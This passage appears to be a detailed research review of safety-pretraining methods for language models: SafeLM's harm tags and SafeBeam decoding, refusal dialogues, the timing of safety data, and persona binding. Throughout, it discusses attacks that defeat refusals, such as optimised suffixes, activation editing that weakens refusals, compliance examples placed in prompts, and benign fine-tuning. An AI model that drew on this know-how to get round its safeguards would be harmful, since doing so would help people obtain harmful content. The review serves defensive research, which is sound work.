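The tagged examples in instruction tuning are harder to assess because Maini and colleagues don't specify whether they put the tags in harmful answers or in refusals. They took the examples from WildGuardMix, one of their two sets of safety examples. Tagged harmful answers would clearly show the model what the tag means, but they would also train it to write harmful answers, which could raise its ASR when SafeBeam is off.

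That last possibility matters because people who download a model don't have to use SafeBeam. Someone who trains it on school mathematics will probably use whatever decoding method their software provides, and an attacker can turn SafeBeam off. In both cases, the 23.0% may be a better guide than the 8.3%, if tagging doesn't make the model worse under ordinary sampling.

There is also less evidence about over-refusal for SafeBeam, because the comparison on harmless requests that sound harmful covers standard and safety pretraining but not SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues did test SafeBeam on everyday requests from the Alpaca set. Models trained longer on the safety data refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful. The researchers suspect that longer training ties the tag more closely to text that is really unsafe.

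### Tags in pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues argue that a model has to learn the tag during pretraining. They compared a model trained with tags from the start to one that had standard pretraining and saw the tag only in instruction tuning. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second.

These two models differ in much more than the timing of the tag, because only the first also trained on rephrased pages, refusal dialogues and moral-education texts. The table arranges the published figures by pretraining data and use of tags.

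| Pretraining data | No tags | Tags in instruction tuning only | Tags in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified corpus | 38.8% | About 30% | Missing |
| With rephrasing, refusals and moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | Missing | About 8% |

The comparison runs diagonally across the table, from the middle of the top row to the end of the bottom row. Without tags, the safety data lower ASR by 16 to 19 points, so they could account for most of the 22-point gap. Decoding might account for more of it, because the 8% depends on SafeBeam and the paper doesn't specify which decoding method produced the 30%.

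Tagging only during instruction tuning also has some value. It coincided with a drop of about 9 points from the standard model's 38.8%, and it required no new pretraining. The missing cell in the bottom row would show how much further benefit pretraining with tags can add for a developer who already has the safety data, and filling it would require only instruction tuning.

Korbak and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding labels partway through standard pretraining while keeping the documents in the same order. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, models scored 0.0013 when trained with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half of training, and 0.0023 with labels for about the last tenth. Using labels from the start also made a model more resistant to adversarial prompting. Its score took ten rounds to reach the level that a model with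 late labels reached after one.

This supports the claim that early labels work better than late ones. But the models with late labels also saw far fewer of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing labels earlier from the effect of seeing more of them. Even the shortest labelled stage took up a tenth of all training, a far larger share than fine-tuning usually gets. Starting late also has a technical disadvantage, because the model's vocabulary has no entry for a new label and the developers have to create one. According to the thesis, the team set the new entries to the average of all the existing ones plus a little random noise, so fine-tuning had to teach their meaning from scratch.

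### The rate of insertion

Maini and colleagues chose the 5% rate over 3% and 10% in tests that always included the other safety data. They attribute its lower ASR to a balance between keeping the tag rare and making the training signal strong. They don't give the ASRs for 3% and 10%, so readers can't tell whether the choice matters much. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between ASRs of 8.3% and 10% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to distinguish the two rates.

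The rate affects how the model learns the tag in several ways.

| Rate | Average number of words up to the first tag | Tags on a 1,000-word page | Highest tag probability for an ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 30 | 3% |
| 5% | 20 | 50 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 10% |

Inserting the tag more often gives the model more examples of it, but also interrupts the text more and reveals sooner that a passage is unsafe, so the model has to rely on the content for less of the passage. If each passage had a single tag at a random place, the model could not predict later tags from earlier ones, and it might learn more about the content from each tag.

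The most useful tag rate to add to the test would be 0%. Training a model on the same returned harmful text without tags would show the effect of the text alone. Comparing that model with the 5% model under ordinary sampling, after identical instruction tuning, would isolate the effect of the tags.

### Controls for the tag and the search

SafeBeam needs an estimate of how harmful each candidate is. An external classifier could provide this instead of a tag, even for a model that has never trained with tags. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests a related idea, in which a second model with stronger safety training, called the anchor, influences the choice of words as the first model writes.

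Across five pairs of models, this raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points, but over-refusal rose for every pair. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, went from refusing 5.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest to refusing 40.0%. Outside guidance can therefore make an untagged model refuse far more often, though in this case it also passed on the anchor's tendency to over-refuse.

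The experiment also suggests that most of the benefit of a guided search comes from guiding the first few tokens. Preparing the beams alone raised Llama 3.1-8B's refusals on AdvBench from 17.5% to 30.4%. Mixing the two models' predictions for just the first three tokens then raised them to 92.7%, and mixing for longer added little. If SafeBeam works the same way, most of its effect would come from the opening words of an answer, before the tag's signal begins to fade. A team could check this by switching SafeBeam off after the first few tokens.

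Several controls would separate the tag from everything that came with it in SafeLM. Most need no new pretraining.

| Control | What it would isolate | New pretraining run? |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged model with ordinary sampling | The benefit that remains without SafeBeam | No |
| Untagged model with plain beam search | The effect of searching for likely answers | No |
| Untagged model with an external classifier in place of the tag | Whether SafeBeam needs a tag at all | No |
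| Untagged model with tagged examples in instruction tuning, using SafeBeam | Whether the tag has to be in pretraining | No |
| Harmful text returned without tags | The effect of the text | Yes |
| The same number of tags at random in safe and unsafe text | The effect of linking the tag to harm | Yes |

Researchers could use locuslab's released model as the untagged model. A tagged model also seems to exist outside the original experiments, since O'Brien and colleagues apparently attacked one.

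SafeLM's own classifiers score complete pages, but SafeBeam has to judge answers that may be only a few words long, and a classifier trained on pages might judge these badly. A fair test would therefore train the external classifier on unfinished passages, using the same safety scores that decided where the tags went. If it matched the 8.3%, developers could add the protection to a finished model and replace the classifier whenever a better one appeared. The tag would still have the advantage of not requiring developers to run a second model.

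If the tags were placed at random, the model would train on the same number of them, but their positions would carry no information about harm. SafeBeam would still discard half the candidates, but essentially at random. Comparing this model with the correctly tagged one, using SafeBeam with both, would show how much of the protection comes from what the model has learned about harm. The tags would also have to be random in the instruction-tuning examples, since even a few correctly placed ones could teach the model the link between tags and harm that the control is meant to remove.

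## Where the components depend on one another

Tags are meant to help a model recognise harmful text, and refusal dialogues show it how to answer a harmful request. Each might do little without the other, or one might make the other unnecessary. SafeLM's step-by-step ablation can't show which is true, because its only model with tags in pretraining also had refusal dialogues. But the project also released checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) outside the ablation, and one has tags without refusal dialogues.

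### Refusal dialogues with and without tags

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six SafeLM checkpoints on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Four of the checkpoints form a two-by-two design. All four were trained on pages with a safety score of 0 and on rephrased pages, with tags, refusal dialogues, both or neither added. The team calls the version with both the full recipe.

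OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Any attempt to fulfil a request, even a partial one, counted as a non-refusal, and general safety advice without actual help counted as a refusal.

A model that refuses more harmful requests is safer, so a positive interaction in refusals means that the components reinforce each other. For the attack success rate (ASR), a negative interaction indicates reinforcement.

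Agnihotri and colleagues chart the counts but don't calculate an interaction. They do report that the model with neither component refused the most harmful requests. Suppose that adding tags to that model costs it a refusals, adding dialogues costs b, and adding both costs c. The interaction is then:

(both) − (tags) − (dialogues) + (neither) = a + b − c

The interaction between the two components is positive whenever the full recipe reduces refusals by less than the sum of the reductions from each component alone. The two components could therefore count as reinforcing each other even if the model refuses less often with both than with neither.

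With 50 requests, only a very large interaction would be distinguishable from chance. The table gives the interaction's standard error, assuming that all answers are independent and that the four models have similar refusal rates.

| Refusal rate of the four models | Standard error of the interaction | Interaction of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.2 requests | 8.5 requests, or 17 points |
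| 80% | 5.7 requests | 11.3 requests, or 23 points |
| 50% | 7.1 requests | 14.1 requests, or 28 points |

Comparing the models request by request would be somewhat more precise, because they all answered the same requests. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty. The team wrote in its checklist that it left out error bars because they were "too expensive", but error bars of this kind can be calculated from the counts alone. GPT-5 judged all 2,000 answers for about $5. Judging ten times as many requests would have cost about $50 and cut the standard errors by two-thirds.

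The full recipe also seems to have had different post-training, a problem that testing more requests wouldn't fix. The names of the other three checkpoints appear to refer to the fourth version of the instruction-tuning mixture, while the full recipe's name refers to the ninth. That name also includes "metamix3p", which may mean that 3% of the instruction-tuning examples were tagged. If so, the full recipe differs from the others in both tuning and pretraining, and even exact counts wouldn't isolate the interaction between tags and refusal dialogues. Tuning the four base models again on the same data would solve this and take little compute. Sam and colleagues tuned a model of this size in less than four hours on four H100 processors.

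The refusal checkpoint probably doesn't include the moral-education texts. Its name lists pages scored 0, rephrased pages scored 1 to 3, and "mild refusal" for scores of 4 and 5, whereas the file name of locuslab's released SafeLM includes moral education. The full recipe's name doesn't include it either, and Agnihotri and colleagues never discuss it, so their full recipe may lack one component of the tagged model in SafeLM's own results. But the refusal checkpoint may make it possible to study refusal dialogues before the moral-education texts are added, which most of the main series' tests don't allow.

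When Agnihotri and colleagues altered the models' internal activations in a way that weakens refusals, the model trained with the full recipe kept its refusals best, and the model with tags but no dialogues also lost few. They describe no special decoding method, so this is some evidence that tagged pretraining affects a model even without SafeBeam, the decoding method that uses the tag to drop risky continuations. SafeLM's published results don't provide such evidence. However, the effect could come from the harmful text that returns to the corpus with the tags rather than from the tags themselves.

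The full recipe's name also closely matches that of the "filtered" SafeLM model in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two teams may have tested the same checkpoint. *Deep Ignorance* found that putting examples of compliance in the prompt led that model to comply with harmful requests. If the checkpoints are the same, the model that was most robust in one test was easy to attack in another.

### A claim about refusal-only training

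Agnihotri and colleagues call interventions that rely on refusals alone the most fragile, but none of the checkpoints they list was trained that way. Their only checkpoint with refusal dialogues also had filtering and rephrasing. They report that adding the dialogues to rephrased data made the model's refusals harder to remove, and the model that lost many of its refusals had rephrasing but no dialogues. These results support combining components, but they don't show how a model with only refusal dialogues would behave.

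The order of the models also conflicts with SafeLM's ranking. Before the alteration, the rephrased model refused more harmful requests than any other model, but in the step-by-step ablation it had a higher ASR than the model with refusal dialogues. SafeLM's ranking used models that had gone through mathematics training, while these checkpoints had only gone through instruction tuning. Differences between models are small at that stage, and a ranking based on 50 requests could easily be due to chance.

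Refusal rate and ASR also measure different behaviour. An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so one model can refuse less than another without giving more harmful answers. Adding refusal dialogues might replace some flat refusals with harmless alternatives, because RefuseWeb's dialogues offer one where it exists. A judge might count some of these answers as attempts to help.

The results also depend on which model judges the answers. Two people labelled 200 answers, ten from each of 20 models, including altered copies, and agreed on 195. GPT-5's totals for each model had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs, but errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out within those totals. Smaller judges did much worse. SmolLM2 and GLM-4, for example, labelled nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that GPT-5 had labelled as non-refusals.

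### The best starting time depends on the test

Sam and colleagues varied when safety data entered the pretraining of 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rephrased pages, refusals and moral-education texts from the beginning. Others trained only on safe pages until the safety data was added after 120 billion tokens (20%) or 360 billion (60%), or trained only on safe pages throughout. The team repeated the experiment with tags and SafeBeam.

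The next table shows which starting times gave the lowest ASR.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unfinished harmful passages | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 0% or 20%, with 20% strongest | 0% |
| Optimised suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

After benign fine-tuning, models did best with a start at 0% or 20%, which is the range given in the paper's conclusion. The abstract recommends a start between 20% and 60% for ordinary sampling and describes the benefit as clearest after benign fine-tuning, but that range is too broad for the fine-tuned models.

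In both base and instruction-tuned models, starting the safety interventions at 20% of pretraining instead of 0% lowers the attack success rate (ASR) under ordinary sampling but raises it under SafeBeam. Because the effect changes direction, start time and decoding method interact regardless of the scale used to measure ASR. Some of this reversal may come from the training data, because the models without tags were also trained without the harmful text that tagging returns to the corpus.

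SafeBeam may work better with an early start because the model has more time to learn which passages the tag belongs in. A model that starts at 0% has all of training to learn this, while one that starts at 60% has only the last 240 billion tokens. SafeBeam relies on that knowledge at every word, whereas ordinary sampling doesn't use it directly.

The linear probe results fit this explanation. For each model, Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it processed 500 safe and 500 unsafe web pages, then tested the classifier on other pages. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen unsafe page as more harmful than a randomly chosen safe one. An earlier start improved AUC slightly without tags and by more with them. The pattern was similar in the first and middle layers, but the classifier separated the pages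 best in the last layer.

Yet the models with the clearest distinction between safe and unsafe pages weren't the safest under ordinary sampling.

The suffix attack is the only test in which SafeBeam did better with a later start. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and don't establish why it happened. The attack optimises a new suffix for each model, so a difference in attack success rate could reflect how well the optimisation went as well as how robust the model was.

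### Timing or quantity

A later start also means less safety data. If safety data keeps the same share of the mixture once it begins, starting at 20% gives a model four-fifths as much safety text as starting at 0%, and starting at 60% gives it two-fifths. Sam and colleagues list this as a limitation in one version of the paper, but reply that ASR doesn't simply rise as the start gets later.

The reply rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, because the model that started at 0% would then have done best on every test. But it doesn't establish that timing matters, because a best quantity of safety data could also explain the results. A model could learn everything useful from 240 billion tokens of a mixture that includes safety texts, and any further safety texts might only displace ordinary writing.

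Two further models would help to separate these explanations:

- One would start at 60% with safety texts at 2.5 times their usual share of the mixture, so that it saw as many of them as a model that starts at 0%.
- The other would get safety texts at their usual share in the first 40% of training and none afterwards. It would see as many as the model that starts at 60%, but early instead of late.

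If quantity explains the results, the first model should behave like the one that starts at 0%, and the second like the one that starts at 60%. Training each model would take six to seven days on 32 H100 processors, at the rate the team reports for its own runs.

The finer distinctions could also be due to chance. The five seeds behind the ASR results repeat only the sampling of answers, so retraining a single model might reverse the order of 20% and 60%. There is better evidence that including the safety data helps in general. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained without it did worst, and Maini and colleagues found the same direction in a separate series.

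### What an early start did to general ability

Starting early did not obviously reduce general ability. The table gives accuracy on seven standard tests together and on two of them separately.

| Start of the safety data | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

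In Sam and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on TriviaQA roughly doubled when the safety interventions started at 0% of pretraining, whereas in SafeLM's ablation, rephrasing slightly lowered it. Accuracy was also much higher in the SafeLM series, at about 33% to 35%, compared with 6% to 13% in Sam and colleagues' experiments. Sam and colleagues gave their models no worked examples, so the models had to work out from the question alone what kind of answer to give. Rephrased pages and refusal dialogues include many conversations, which could teach a model to answer questions directly without teaching it any new facts. If so, the gain comes from learning the format, and it would shrink if the prompt contained a few examples.

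### Answers that match the pretraining data

Post-training can change which benefits of pretraining are visible in the finished model. Pretraining on toxic forum text helped mainly when researchers later steered the model, and removing medical words from the pretraining data made refusals easier to teach. Minder and colleagues measured this kind of dependence directly in models that had learned to comment on web pages in the first person, as a character with fixed values.

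They tuned their 3-billion-parameter models on the same prompts, using either the original answers from the source datasets or answers that a language model had rewritten in the character's voice. To measure the interaction between pretraining and post-training, they calculated how much the rewritten answers improved the model with reflections throughout pretraining, then subtracted the improvement in the untreated model. They made the same calculation for the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which either matched the one in pretraining or was an ordinary one.

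The largest interaction was on the dilemmas about AI behaviour. The model with reflections throughout beat the untreated model by 18.2 points, but only with the rewritten answers. The interaction would account for the full 18.2 points if the two models had scored the same with the original answers. Matching the marker had little effect. Tuning has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining, a process Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

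Besides differing in voice, the rewritten answers are about 36% shorter than the originals by the team's token counts, and they refer to articles of the constitution. Subtracting the untreated model's gain removes the effect of anything that helps both models equally, as shorter answers might.

The calculation can't fully separate shared values from shared style, because the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote both the reflections and the rewritten answers. A model trained on the reflections had already learned Qwen's style. A team could test whether style is enough by having Qwen write equally reflective answers based on a different constitution, and whether values are enough by keeping the constitution and using another writer. If the character's values are what matters, the value gains should persist with a different writer.

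Another experiment shows more directly that content from pretraining can reach the finished assistant. For each of five articles of the constitution, the team removed every post-training example that cited the article, then gave the model prompts for which the reference answers had cited it. The untreated model never cited the missing article, since it had never come across it. The model with reflections throughout still did, at an average of 21% of its usual rate. Its rate fell to zero for one of the five articles, which is rare in the pretraining data, and stayed above zero for the others. The result makes it unlikely that the assistant learned everything about the character in post-training, although citing an article isn't the same as acting on it.

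### Refusals followed a different pattern

Matching the answers to the character added less benefit for attack success rate than for the AI dilemmas. The rewritten answers made every model more resistant to attacks, including models with no reflections.

The effect of the reflections' timing also depended on the measure. Adding reflections only in the final stage lowered ASR, but the resulting model responded to the matched answers on the AI dilemmas much as the untreated model did. Similarly, Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce safety text was often later with ordinary sampling than with SafeBeam. The best time may depend on whether developers want a habit of refusing, a set of values, or a signal that a decoding method can use.

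Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, keeping the total at 300,000 conversations. ASR fell sharply when the first safety examples were added, but fell only modestly further beyond a share of 5%. Models with reflections had the lowest ASR at every share. More safety examples barely changed the choices in the dilemmas, where the models with reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead.

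Refusals also depended more on the format of the conversation than choices in the value tests did. When the team presented its test questions in a format that the models hadn't seen in post-training, all the models became much easier to attack. Those with reflections lost the most resistance, but their choices in the value tests barely changed. A safety team could therefore conclude that a pretraining method has failed if it measures only refusals, or miss how easily the model helps with harmful requests if it measures only values.

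### How far the result might extend to SafeLM

On the AI dilemmas, including reflections throughout pretraining beat including them in the final stage by about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion. On the harder constitution questions, the lead grew from about 7 points to 14. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed with model size. SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters, so a comparable experiment on it might show little effect on values even if the same dependence would appear in larger models.

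Model size may not be the reason for the growth. The larger models also trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and their data included 51.4 million reflections instead of 10 million. SafeLM has as few parameters as the smaller models but trained on more text than either group. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with the full set of reflections, and comparing it with an untreated model, would show whether longer training is enough to produce the growth.

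The improvement varied by type of risk and was largest for deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable target at the expense of its real purpose. On dilemmas about resisting human corrections, however, the untreated model made the fewest risky choices. The categories overlap and some are small, with 61 dilemmas about privacy compared with 586 about deception. The team found many of the dataset's original risk labels unreliable and used only the dilemmas whose labels passed a check by Claude Opus 4.8. The models ranked the same with the original labels, so the check doesn't explain the result.

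The choice of questions is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap, but replicating the gap in a second pair of pretrained models would make the case for persona binding much stronger.

SafeLM's refusal dialogues deliberately use many voices. This might make its refusals depend less on a particular style of tuning, but it could also leave post-training without a single character to attach the assistant to. Minder and colleagues retested SafeLM but had no matching model trained without the safety data, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

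### Further training removes refusals first

Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on chemistry lessons. Afterwards, the models that had seen reflections throughout pretraining were not clearly better at keeping their refusals, but they kept their lead in values, though every model got worse on the constitution questions and the AI dilemmas.

The chemistry training made this harder to measure because it changed how the models answered. The constitution questions require a single letter, but after the chemistry training the models tended to begin a sentence instead. The combined probability they gave the four answer letters fell to between 12% and 14%, from 60% for the model with reflections throughout and 86% for the untreated model. The model with reflections scored 40.1% with the original prompt, and between 55% and 57%, depending on the wording, when the team supplied the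 start of a sentence for it to finish.

This model had scored 66.7% before the chemistry training. Measured with the original prompt, it would have appeared to lose about 27 points, but at least 15 of those came from the form of the answer. Benign fine-tuning on school mathematics could change the form of answers similarly, and this might also distort SafeLM's ASR figures.

SafeLM's safety data gave some protection against benign fine-tuning, even without SafeBeam. This doesn't necessarily contradict the chemistry result. SafeLM's pretraining data contains explicit refusals, whereas the standard reflections express values. The further training also differed in length, with 60,000 chemistry samples compared with about 7,500 problems in the GSM8K training set. SafeLM's advantage might disappear under longer training, or refusal dialogues might protect refusals in a way that reflections don't.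 Training SafeLM and its comparison model on the chemistry data would distinguish these explanations without new pretraining.

Mixing a few safety examples into the chemistry material preserved refusals in every model, however it was pretrained. A company that does all the further training itself can add such examples, so safety pretraining may do little more to protect its model's refusals. Safety pretraining matters more when other people retrain the model.
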